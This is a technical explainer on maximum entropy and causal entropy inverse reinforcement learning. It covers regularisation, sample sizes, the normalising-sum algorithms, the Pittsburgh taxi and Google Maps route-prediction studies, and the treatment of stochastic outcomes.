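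With few demonstrations, a model with few parameters may do better than a neural network. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared several rewards on the paths of visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The rewards used a visitor's position in the room and distances from 13 exhibits as features, and were trained on 18 paths. A distance-based reward with 15 parameters predicted visitors' positions more accurately than a neural network with 1,601. The test used only four paths, so the ranking is uncertain. The distance-based reward also did best in a larger simulated test, where the true reward depended on a combination of two distances that a linear reward could not represent.

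### Regularisation

Suppose the commuter takes the 10-minute route on all ten trips. The observed average is then 10 minutes, which the model's average can approach but never reach. Every decrease in the weight raises the likelihood, so the weight falls without limit and the predicted probability of a slower route approaches zero. Ten trips are not good evidence that the commuter would never take a slower route.

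The same thing happens less obviously when there are many features. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, encountered it when mapping where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. They explain that sample averages almost never equal the true averages, so requiring the model to match the sample exactly excludes even the true distribution. With enough features, the model gives probability only to the kinds of places where someone has already recorded the bird.

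Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights. A common method is to subtract λθ² for each weight θ from the average log-likelihood, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the commuter who always takes the fastest route gets a weight of −1.13, instead of one that falls without limit. The commuter with the mixed record gets −0.29 instead of −0.32.

Another penalty subtracts β|θ| for each weight. Dudík and colleagues show that this is equivalent to letting each of the model's averages differ from the observed average by up to β. If β is 0.1 minutes, the commuter's expected trip can last from 11.1 to 11.3 minutes. The maximum-entropy solution is at the upper limit, 11.3, which corresponds to a weight of −0.28. If β is 0.8 or more, the permitted range includes 12 minutes, the average when routes are picked at random, and the weight becomes exactly zero. This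 penalty therefore tends to remove features with weak evidence.

It also makes a very large number of features practical. For k features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and n samples, Dudík and colleagues prove that the expected log loss exceeds that of the best weights by at most an amount proportional to the total size of those weights times √(log k / n). If that total stays the same, going from 22 features to 2,200 requires only about 2.5 times as many samples for the same guarantee.

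Both penalties pull the weights towards zero. This usually improves predictions, but an analyst who reads the weights as preferences will conclude that the commuter minds travel time less than the recorded trips indicate. The analyst also chooses the strength of the penalty, normally by testing predictions on trips left out of the fit.

### How many demonstrations

Ten trips determine the commuter's weight only roughly. The standard error is 1/√(n × variance of trip length), where n is the number of trips. At the fitted weight of −0.32 the variance is 2.19, so the standard error is about 0.21. The original guess of −0.5 is within one standard error of the fitted weight, and the ten trips are only 1.4 times as probable under −0.32 as under −0.5. With 1,000 trips the standard error would be about 0.02.

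Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for linear rewards. They show that the squared error in the weights and the excess log loss (the expected log loss beyond what the best weights would give) both fall in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning had the excess loss falling only as 1/√n, so cutting the bound on it to a tenth took 100 times as many demonstrations. Under the new guarantee, it takes about 10 times as many. The unsquared error in the weights still falls as 1/√n, as it does for the commuter.

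The proof measures errors in the weights relative to the curvature of the likelihood, so an error that hardly changes behaviour counts as small. The proof requires some curvature in every direction and enough demonstrations for the estimate to be close to its target. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the squared weight error when outcomes are certain and the agent follows the exponential formula.

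In that favourable case, the average excess log loss is close to k/(2n) for k weights and n demonstrations. A model with 22 weights fitted to 1,850 trips would have an excess loss of only about 0.006 per trip. With a small set of features, the number of demonstrations therefore soon stops being the main problem.

The 1/n rate also holds when the model is wrong, but the estimate then converges to the weights that fit best within that model. If the analyst leaves out the bakery, the estimated weight on minutes converges to −0.32 as the number of trips grows, although the commuter's actual weight is −0.40.

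### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method in 2008 on their Pittsburgh taxi data, which they believed to be the largest set of demonstrations yet used for inverse reinforcement learning. After cleaning the data, they used 20% of the trips to fit the weights on the 22 features and kept the other 80% (7,403 trips) for testing.

Every trip has its own destination, so each needs its own normalising sum. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights do not depend on the destination, which let them fit one set to all the trips. They used a gradient method that multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. This has an effect similar to the β|θ| penalty.

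For each test trip, a model received the origin and destination and predicted the route:

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Junction rule, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Junction rule, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
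| Trajectory formula | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The trajectory formula performed best on every measure. It matched at least 90% of the distance on about 730 more trips than the fastest-route rule did, but it matched less than 90% on nearly half of all trips.

The row for the junction rule's lowest-cost route helps explain the gap between the two probabilistic models. Under the trajectory formula, the most likely route is always the one with the lowest cost. Using the junction rule's weights to find the lowest-cost route raises its match from 77.30% to 77.74%. The remaining difference of about one percentage point comes from the weights.

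An average log probability of −6.85 means that the model typically gave the driver's exact route a probability of about 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the junction rule. Both probabilities are small because a city offers many slightly different routes. The paper is inconsistent about whether the log probabilities are for training trips or test trips, so they are weaker evidence about prediction than the other two columns.

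Restricting the trajectory formula to reasonably good paths made fitting much faster and excluded most routes that go round in circles. But it also affects the fitted weights, which depend on the alternatives the analyst includes, even if the agent never takes them. Suppose the commuter's city has 20 more routes of 30 minutes each. Each is very unlikely at a weight of −0.32, but together they raise the expected trip from 11.2 minutes to 11.5, so the weight has to fall to −0.38 to match the record again.

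Ziebart and colleagues reported the learned costs in seconds, scaled so that interstate driving counts as travel at 65 miles per hour. For example, each additional road segment cost 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. Expressing one cost in terms of another removes the effect of temperature, which scales all the weights equally.

These weights describe the 25 drivers as a group. Ziebart and colleagues also surveyed 21 students for *Navigate Like a Cabbie* and found that they disagreed widely about the best route between two familiar places. In each of six conditions, such as rush hour or snow, at most eight students preferred the same route, and 15 students changed their choice depending on the conditions. A single set of weights for all drivers and times treats this variation as noise.

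The second study therefore added features for time of day, day of the week, accidents, congestion and closures, as well as a separate feature for every road segment. This produced hundreds of thousands of weights, and Ziebart and colleagues penalised their squares to keep them small. The model matched 82.6% of route distance, and 61.0% of trips met the 90% standard. Both results are better than in the first study, but the researchers had also increased the training share from 20% of trips to 80%, so the comparison does not show how much the new features helped. A separate test on 55,725 turns isolated the effect of the contextual information, which raised the share of correct predictions from 91.0% to 93.2%. The best model based on how often drivers had made each turn before was correct 86.2% of the time.

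The fitted model can also guess where a driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, if a driver has travelled from A to B, the probability of each destination is

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination)

Each Z is the normalising sum for routes between the two places. The ratio is large if the driver is now better placed to reach the destination than at the start. Suppose a driver with a weight of −0.32 per minute heads west and is now four minutes closer to the airport and four minutes further from the stadium. If there is one sensible route to each destination and the two destinations were equally likely at the start, the odds are now about 13 to 1 in favour of the airport.

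Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 1,881 trips from the second study. After the first 10% of a trip, the model's best prediction was off by 6.7 kilometres on average, compared with 7.7 for Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes. After 60%, Predestination was slightly better, at 4.5 kilometres compared with 4.7. After 90%, the model was still off by 3.3 kilometres. However, taxi drivers are hard to predict because they go to many more places than most people, and the model had no information about how much of the trip remained.

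## Computing the normalising sum over long horizons

Every gradient step needs the model's expected features, which depend on the normalising sum Z. The commuter's Z has only three terms, but the number of terms grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with four actions at each step has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible trajectories over 50 steps. A computer that listed a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

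A program can compute the sum without listing its terms. Trajectories that pass through the same junction have the same possible continuations, so the program can add up those continuations once and reuse the total. Ziebart and colleagues use a backward pass to compute Z, then a forward pass to compute the expected features.

### The backward and forward passes

Let Z(s) be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the ways to get from state s to the destination. At the destination itself Z is 1, because the only continuation is to stop, which scores zero. For every other state,

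Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) × Z(s′)

where the sum runs over the actions a available in s, r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action, and s′ is the state it leads to. The logarithm of Z(s) is the soft value of s.

The commuter's three routes can form a small network. One road runs directly from home to work and takes 14 minutes. Another takes 4 minutes to reach a roundabout, and from there two roads lead to work, one taking 6 minutes and the other 8. With a weight of −0.5 per minute, the backward pass gives

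Z(work) = 1

Z(roundabout) = exp(−3) + exp(−4) = 0.0681

Z(home) = exp(−2) × 0.0681 + exp(−7) = 0.01013

The last figure equals the Z found earlier by listing the routes. The probability of each action is its share of the total at its state. At home, the commuter heads for the roundabout with probability 0.91 and takes the direct road with probability 0.09. At the roundabout, the commuter takes the 6-minute road with probability 0.731 and the 8-minute road with probability 0.269.

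The forward pass starts at home with a probability of 1 and carries it along the roads. The commuter uses the 4-minute road with probability 0.91, the 6-minute road with probability 0.91 × 0.731 = 0.665, the 8-minute road with probability 0.245 and the direct road with probability 0.09. Multiplying these by the roads' lengths gives the expected trip:

0.91 × 4 + 0.665 × 6 + 0.245 × 8 + 0.09 × 14 = 10.85 minutes

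Real maps contain loops, so Z(s) can depend on states whose own values depend on Z(s). The program therefore updates every state repeatedly, and after N rounds Z(s) covers all trips of up to N steps. If each action has one outcome, then with 10,000 states and four actions, 50 rounds take 10,000 × 4 × 50 = 2 million operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. If every action could lead to any of the 10,000 states, they would take 20 billion.

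The shortcut works only if the state contains everything that affects later rewards. For example, a model that penalises crossing the same bridge twice needs a state that records whether the driver has already crossed it. Left turns are also difficult to model if the states are junctions, because a turn depends on both the road in and the road out. Oyama (2022) explains in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* that many route-choice models use road segments as states for this reason, as Ziebart and colleagues did.

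Long trips also produce numbers too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. A trip with a score of −1,000 contributes about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to Z, which a computer rounds to zero. Programs avoid this by storing logarithms and taking out the largest score, c, before exponentiating:

log Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + log Σ exp(xᵢ − c)

For two trips with scores of −1,000 and −1,001, this gives −1,000 + log(1 + e⁻¹) = −999.69.

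### Errors in the original algorithm

Snoswell and colleagues found that the 2008 algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues and its 2010 revision only approximate the expected visits to each state, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their proof uses an artificial world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. In this world, the original forward pass gives equal expected visits to all states, whatever the rewards. But the visits should be unequal, because the trajectory formula, as extended to random outcomes, makes trajectories through high-reward states more probable.

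The original algorithm also applies the same action probabilities at every step. With a fixed horizon, the correct probabilities depend on how many steps remain, because an agent with three steps left has fewer possible paths ahead than one with 30.

The exact algorithm of Snoswell and colleagues keeps two totals for each state. The forward total α sums the exponentiated scores of all partial trajectories that reach state s at step t. The backward total β does the same for all continuations from s. The probability of being in s at step t is then

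α × β / Z

Demonstrations of different lengths make this slower, because each length needs its own table of backward totals. The running time then grows with the square of the longest demonstration's length. Snoswell and colleagues restore linear growth by adding an artificial state with zero reward, which an agent can enter at any time but cannot leave. They extend every short demonstration with visits to this state until all have the same length, so one table is enough. The change made the program about 10 times faster on a grid of 16 squares and about 100 times faster on one of 64, without altering the learned reward.

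They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a 16-square grid of ice and often slides the wrong way. They measured how much value an agent loses, under the true reward, by acting optimally for the learned reward. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 version and 597 for the 2010 version.

They also fitted a model to 13,551 taxi trips on a map of Porto with 292,604 road segments. Fitting took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation. The exact algorithm predicted held-out routes better than a rule that always chose the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights both did far worse than that rule. The trajectory formula did much better in the Pittsburgh study, perhaps because Ziebart and colleagues had restricted it to reasonably good paths.

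### What remains expensive

The number of operations is small only if there are few states, and each yes-or-no variable added to the state doubles the number of states. If a driver's choices depend on whether the car has already been to a petrol station, the model needs two copies of every road segment, one for before the stop and one for after. Twenty such variables turn 10,000 states into about 10 billion, and each pass then takes about 2 trillion operations.

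Models of a person's whole day face this problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) gives the example of someone who must drop a child at school, reach work on time and perhaps buy groceries on the way home. The state has to include the time, the location, the remaining commitments, the available vehicles and the money spent so far.

Continuous states cannot be listed one by one, and dividing them into a grid produces far too many cells, as with the robot arm, whose grid has a trillion. Z has an exact formula when the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic, but most other continuous problems need approximations.

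The sum is even harder to compute for text. When a language model writes, the state is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The backward pass therefore has no shared states to reuse and saves no work over listing every possible text. *rePIRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards for language models' reasoning, treats Z as intractable and approximates it from sampled trajectories.

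Even on a road map, the algorithm must repeat the passes for every destination at every gradient step. In the Pittsburgh study, full passes of 200 steps for each training trip would have taken about 670 billion operations per gradient step. In robotics, each gradient step often contains its own reinforcement-learning run. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) warns that this nesting can make training unstable as well as slow, especially with continuous or high-dimensional states.

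### When the sum is infinite

If the model sets no limit on the number of steps, Z has infinitely many terms, because a driver could circle the block any number of times before arriving. Long detours usually add little to Z because their scores are low. In a small network in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019), paths with two or more loops have a probability of only 0.0009. But if the penalty for using each road is small enough, long detours make up most of Z.

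Consider a driver who can stop at any junction for free or continue along one of two roads, each at cost c. There are 2ⁿ possible trips of n roads, and each contributes exp(−cn), so

Z = Σ 2ⁿ exp(−cn) = Σ (2e⁻ᶜ)ⁿ

Each additional road doubles the number of trips but multiplies each trip's contribution by e⁻ᶜ. The sum is finite only if 2e⁻ᶜ is below 1, so c must exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

| Cost per road | 2e⁻ᶜ | Z | Average roads per trip | Backward updates to get within 1% of Z |
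|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.736 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 0.899 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 43 |
| 0.70 | 0.993 | 146 | 145 | 672 |
| 0.69 | 1.003 | infinite | – | – |

Near the threshold, a tiny change in cost turns a short trip into an endless one. At a cost of 0.69, Z is infinite even though every road has a negative reward, so making all rewards negative does not guarantee a finite Z. A program that solves Z = 1 + 2e⁻ᶜZ directly may not detect that Z is infinite. At a cost of 0.69 it returns Z = −317, which is impossible for a sum of positive terms.

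On a general map, 2e⁻ᶜ corresponds to the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix that holds exp(reward) for each road, with the destination left out. In the long run, the total contribution of paths grows by this factor with each extra step. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, prove that the training loss is finite if this eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. The eigenvalue can take a lot of computation to find, but there is a quicker sufficient test. If, for every state, the values of exp(reward) on the roads out of it add up to less than 1, the sum is finite.

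Ziebart and colleagues point out that the best-fitting weights always give a finite sum if every demonstration reaches its destination. The sum can still become infinite while the weights are being fitted. When the model's trips are shorter than the recorded ones, the gradient pushes the rewards towards zero, and too large a step can make the sum diverge. Barnes and colleagues saw this in training as large spikes in the loss, which tended to occur when rewards were close to zero. They managed it by choosing starting weights, step sizes and stopping conditions carefully. They also prove that, for linear rewards, the weights that give a finite sum form a convex set, so every point on a straight line between two such sets of weights also gives a finite sum.

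Economists who model route choice have the same difficulty. According to Oyama, they have often included only features that deter people from a route, such as travel time, and added a fixed penalty for U-turns. These measures don't guarantee a finite sum, and they prevent a model from representing anything that attracts people to a street.

Oyama solves this by limiting the number of steps. A traveller may be in a given place at step t only if the destination is still reachable within the remaining steps. Z then has finitely many terms whatever the weights are. With this limit, Oyama estimated a positive effect of street greenery on pedestrians' routes in a city centre, where the unrestricted model failed numerically. The limited model also predicted routes better, because it excluded long detours and repeated loops. However, the analyst's choice of limit can affect the fitted weights, because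 it changes which routes are included in the sum.

### Fitting a reward to the world's roads

Barnes and colleagues applied these methods to the road network in Google Maps, which has about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million, all collected over two weeks from people using navigation. The average drive covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years.

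*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) divides the map into regions and fits a separate reward model for each, because no single machine could hold the whole problem. A region cannot be smaller than a metropolitan area, because it must contain every reasonable route for each trip. The fitted weights, and possibly the preferences behind them, also varied by place. A model trained in Barcelona lost 9.1% in accuracy when applied to Syracuse, New York.

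The first improvement was to the starting values for the backward pass. Normally the pass starts with 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else, and information spreads outwards by one road per update, so a trip of 100 segments needs at least 100 updates before its origin has a nonzero value. Barnes and colleagues instead start each state at the exponentiated score of its best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds quickly. At the commuter's roundabout this gives exp(−3) = 0.0498, close to the correct value of 0.0681. The best route is one term of the sum, so the starting value is never too high. The new starting values made training 16% faster without reducing accuracy.

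The second was to compress the map. Graphics processors work best on rectangular tables, so if a few junctions have many exits, the program must reserve that much space for every junction. Barnes and colleagues split these junctions into several smaller ones. They also merged any state that had only one exit into the next state, since the driver has no choice there. Together, these changes reduced a test network from 124,402 states to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy.

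Some standard numerical methods did not help. Solving the forward pass directly as a set of linear equations was faster only on maps of up to about 10,000 states. Arnoldi iteration, an eigenvector method, was accurate near the destination but failed further away, where the values of Z(s) are tiny, and sometimes returned negative numbers there. A driver's choice at a distant junction depends on the ratio between these tiny values, so errors too small to matter near the destination can ruin the predictions elsewhere.

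### Planning in detail for only a few steps

The largest change was to the behavioural model. Barnes and colleagues' method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, starts from the best-route values and applies only H backward updates. In the resulting model, the agent chooses probabilistically for H steps and then follows the best route to the destination. The sum therefore includes every combination of the next H choices but only one continuation after each, so it has finitely many terms and is always finite.

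Three earlier methods are special cases of this method. With no limit on H, it becomes the full trajectory formula. With H = 1, it becomes the junction rule of Ramachandran and Amir, which compares the best continuation of each turn. With H = 0, it always follows the best route, as in maximum-margin planning.

In a test of several horizons, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes, though accuracy differed between horizons by only a few tenths of a percentage point. It also trained 70% faster than the full formula. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many alternatives nearby and only a rough route beyond, but they didn't test this directly.

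### Where the improvement came from

The main measure of accuracy is the share of trips in which the highest-reward route exactly matches the route the person took. In the worldwide driving test, the final model matched 49.6% of trips. A hand-tuned baseline, which used travel time plus penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8%. Barnes and colleagues report this as a 15.9% relative improvement. They report a 24.1% improvement for two-wheeled vehicles such as scooters, but they tested these in nine metropolitan areas because they had no worldwide data for them.

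The exact-match score improved by nearly seven percentage points, and a measure of overlap between the predicted and actual routes rose from 69% to 72%. About half of the routes still did not match exactly, although many were close.

The tests in the nine metropolitan areas separate the effect of the planner from that of the reward model. The linear reward had 3,900 parameters worldwide and the neural network 144,000. A third model had one weight for every road segment, about 360 million in total, with a penalty to keep most of them at zero. The table gives the share of driving routes that matched exactly:

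| Planner | Linear reward | Neural network | One weight per segment | Network plus segment weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route only | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Junction rule | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Full trajectory formula | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

In these areas the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7%. Replacing the linear reward with the largest one added 4.4 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the planner. With the largest reward, the three probabilistic planners were within half a point of one another and at least three points better than the best-route planner.

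The new planner beat the full formula by 0.23 points for driving (p = 0.051) and the junction rule by 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both differences significant, but neither meets the usual 5% threshold. They argue that their test is conservative because all the planners were tested on the same trips. The planner's clearer benefit is its speed, which makes it practical to train a large reward model.

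The test scores only the highest-reward route, so it misses differences in how accurately the planners assign probabilities to routes. With the full formula, adding a weight for every segment to the linear reward raised exact matches from 45.2% to 49.2%, but it made the probabilities much worse, increasing the average negative log probability of the drivers' routes from 4.4 to 26.7. Adding the neural network as well reduced that average to 2.9.

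Google Maps needs only the best route. It computes the reward of every road segment once, stores the results and answers each request with an ordinary fast search. Since the rewards apply to any destination, it does not have to store a separate policy for each.

Some of the 360 million weights correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the baseline sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed and people regularly drove through, so the fitted model gave that segment a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map showed a usable road where posts blocked the way, and the model gave it a large negative reward. Both weights improve the recommended routes, but they describe the state of the road, and with a correct map the model could explain the same choices without them. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their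 model learns some rewards that do not reflect people's true preferences.

The trips come from people using navigation, who often follow the suggested route, so part of the record reflects Google's earlier recommendations. Tran and colleagues raise this concern and also note that the evaluation is proprietary. Privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trips, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test.

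Their review covers work up to August 2026, and the Google Maps study is still its example of a problem with hundreds of millions of states. Tran and colleagues identify repeating the calculation for each destination as a main remaining computational burden for large networks. Barnes and colleagues propose grouping trips that end at the same place, so that one backward pass could be used for all of them, but they did not test this.

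## Handling outcomes the agent does not control

The backward pass for road travel relies on each turn leading to one known street. In other settings, an action can have several outcomes. A robot's wheels may slip, or a drawbridge may be up. A trajectory then records both the agent's choices and their chance outcomes, but only the choices are evidence about the reward.

### The 2008 treatment of chance

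In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled chance by imagining a table, drawn at random before the agent starts, that lists the next state for every action in every state. Given such a table o, outcomes are certain and the exponential formula applies. Averaging over tables gives

P(τ) = Σ P(o) × exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ, o)

where the sum runs over the tables compatible with the trajectory τ. They call this distribution "generally intractable". With 100 states, four actions in each and two possible outcomes per action, there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, tables, and each has its own normalising sum.

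They therefore assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the normalising sum is the same for every table. This leads to an approximation:

P(τ) ≈ exp(θ · f(τ)) × Π P(s′ | s, a) / Z(θ)

The product runs over the transition probabilities along the trajectory. The only change to the backward pass is to weight each possible next state by its probability. The Pittsburgh results don't depend on the approximation, because the road model had no random outcomes. But the idea of putting the dynamics into the trajectory distribution still appears, for instance in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

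### A gamble

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that pays 1 point or a risky one that pays +4 or −4 with equal chance. The risky action pays 0 on average, so it is the worse choice for anyone who wants points. The approximation gives the two actions these weights:

safe: exp(1) = 2.72

risky: ½ exp(4) + ½ exp(−4) = 27.31

The probability of the risky action is 27.31 / 30.03 = 0.91. Nearly all of that probability is on the winning trajectory, although no policy could win more than half the time.

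*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the error by moving the transition probability into the exponent, where it becomes a "log cost". The winning trajectory then scores 4 + log ½ = 3.31, as if the agent could choose to win by giving up 0.69 points. The losing trajectory has so little effect that if the loss were 100 points instead of 4, the probability of gambling would still be 0.91. The model would also predict that the agent prefers a one-in-a-million chance of 20 points, with nothing otherwise, to the safe point more than 99% of the time.

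The intractable formula is easy to compute for a single coin, and it gives the risky action a probability of 0.48. The agent gambles 95% of the time when the coin wins in the table, and less than 1% of the time when it loses. The formula therefore describes an agent who sees the coin before choosing. The normalising sums are 57.3 for the winning table and 2.7 for the losing one, so the assumption that they are equal is badly wrong here.

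The error also distorts inference. Suppose an agent gambles 27% of the time, and an analyst uses the approximation to fit a single weight on points. The approximation puts the probability of gambling at 0.49 or more for any weight. The closest fit is a weight of about 0.06, which suggests that the agent hardly cares about points. The gradient algorithm from 2008 does no better. Its forward pass uses the true odds, so the model never averages more than 0.51 points a round, while the agent averages 0.73. The gradient therefore keeps raising the weight on points, and beyond 0.06 every increase makes the model gamble more. The approximation treats everyone as risk-seeking, though only some people are.

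### Causal entropy

*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) points out that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories may give a solution that does not factor into a policy multiplied by the true dynamics, in which case no agent could produce it. Requiring the true dynamics is still not enough because, as Rawat and Rust note, trajectory entropy includes the randomness of the transitions. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain outcome and a coin flip, and does not care which outcome it gets. Maximising trajectory entropy would give the coin flip a probability of ⅔, because its unpredictability accounts for two of the three possible trajectories.

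Ziebart and colleagues solved both problems in 2010 by fixing the dynamics and maximising only the unpredictability of the actions. Causal entropy is

H(A‖S) = −E[Σ log P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

Each action's surprise depends on the states and actions up to that moment. Ordinary conditional entropy would also use later states, which can reveal the action. For example, if the agent ended up with 4 points, it must have gambled. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the principle to very large populations of interacting agents and likewise explains "causal" as ruling out the use of future information.

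For an agent who gambles 27% of the time, the entropy of whole trajectories is 0.77. The coin accounts for 0.19 of this, and the causal entropy is the remaining 0.58.

The optimisation problem is to choose the policy that will

maximise H(A‖S)

subject to E[f(τ)] = f̃ and Σ P(a | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) = 1 at every step

where the expectation uses the known dynamics. If each state contains everything relevant about the past, the solution depends only on the current state and the time remaining.

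### The soft value recursion

As before, the multipliers on the feature constraints act as reward weights. For fixed weights, the policy π must maximise the expected total of r(s, a) − log π(a | s). The solution is easiest to find by starting at the last step, where the problem in each state is to

maximise Σ π(a | s) × (r(s, a) − log π(a | s))

with probabilities that add up to one. Setting the derivatives to zero makes π(a | s) proportional to exp(r(s, a)). Substituting this back gives a maximum of log Σ exp(r(s, a)), which is the soft value V(s) of the state.

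One step earlier, an action earns its immediate reward plus the average soft value of the states it may lead to. This total, Q(s, a), takes the place of r(s, a), and the problem is otherwise the same. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

In the gamble, Q is 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, so the agent takes the risky action with probability 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27.

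The logarithm of summed exponentials is a "soft" maximum. For values of 1 and 0 it is 1.31, and for 10 and 0 it is 10.00005. Replacing it with the ordinary maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, the standard planning algorithm that Richard Bellman published in 1957. The recursion therefore approaches ordinary planning as rewards become large relative to the randomness in the agent's choices.

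The approximation differs from this recursion in one place. Where the causal-entropy model adds the average soft value of the next state, the approximation adds

log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) derives the same expression by asking which actions are likely given that the agent acts optimally throughout. He shows that the expression is optimistic because one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even if terrible outcomes are more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to allow only distributions that keep the true transition probabilities.

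The expression is never smaller than the average, and it equals the average if the next soft value is certain. When the possible values are close together, the excess is about half their variance. With stakes of ±0.4 instead of ±4, the approximation overvalues the gamble by 0.08 instead of 3.31. The approximation may therefore be acceptable where chance has little effect on what follows, but its error grows quickly with the stakes.

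In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues described their first treatment as approximate and offered a replacement. The recursion printed in that paper averages Z(s′), whereas the 2010 recursion averages log Z(s′), so anyone implementing the method should use the 2010 version.

### Predicting actions as information arrives

The worst-case guarantee for maximum entropy also holds for maximum causal entropy. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each action just before the agent takes it and is scored by log loss. Ziebart and colleagues prove that forecasting with the maximum-causal-entropy policy gives the lowest expected loss in the worst case, where the agent may follow any policy that matches the known feature averages.

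For example, the agent could also be offered a second gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. A forecaster who knows only that the agent averages 0.73 points a round can infer that it gambles 27% of the time, but not how often it picks each gamble. The causal-entropy model gives each gamble a probability of 13.5%, so its expected loss is 0.77 whichever gamble the agent prefers. A forecaster who gave one gamble a higher probability would have a higher expected loss against an agent who preferred the other. The 2008 approximation gives the larger gamble a higher probability, although there is no evidence that the agent prefers it.

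The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the dynamics and uses only information already revealed. It also assumes that the feature averages are correct and that some policy can produce them. Ziebart and colleagues add the assumption that every action has some chance of occurring, though they say simple modifications remove this condition. The assumption about the dynamics is demanding in practice, because the guarantee no longer holds if the coin is biased and the forecaster thinks it is fair.

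### The simulated helicopter and other tests

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter with linear dynamics and random disturbances. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller to produce five imperfect demonstrations of 100 steps each. They fitted one cost function with maximum-margin planning and another with maximum causal entropy, computed the optimal controller for each, and scored both controllers with the true cost function.

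The maximum-margin controller performed poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The causal-entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. Its model treats some of the demonstrator's errors as noise, which the final controller leaves out.

Part of this result is expected from theory. If the true cost is quadratic, matching the demonstrations' average squares and products of the state and action variables also matches their expected cost. Ziebart and colleagues state that the optimal controller for the learned cost can then do no worse than the demonstrations. The experiment shows that the method tolerates clumsy demonstrations, but it is weak evidence about how the method handles chance. With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and disturbances of fixed size, the disturbances only add a constant to the soft values and do not change the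 policy. The experiment also did not compare the method with the 2008 approximation.

A second experiment did compare the two treatments of chance. Three agents chased or avoided one another on a grid of 16 squares, and their moves succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. Ziebart and colleagues fitted each model to five runs of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. Across six versions of the game, the causal-entropy model consistently predicted actions better than a model that valued actions in the same optimistic way as the 2008 approximation. The agents followed optimal policies for randomly chosen horizons, so neither model had the advantage of having generated the data.

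The method can also handle an agent who sees only part of the situation. In a third simulation, a mechanic tested and replaced parts of a car that would not start, balancing the owner's cost, the garage's profit and time. The causal-entropy model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data.

### Maximum likelihood or min-max

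The weights still have to be estimated from a finite record of behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues wrote in 2010 that gradient methods would converge to the maximum-likelihood weights because the problem is convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that there are two different problems involved, which have the same solution if outcomes are certain or the data are unlimited, but different solutions when outcomes are random and the data are finite.

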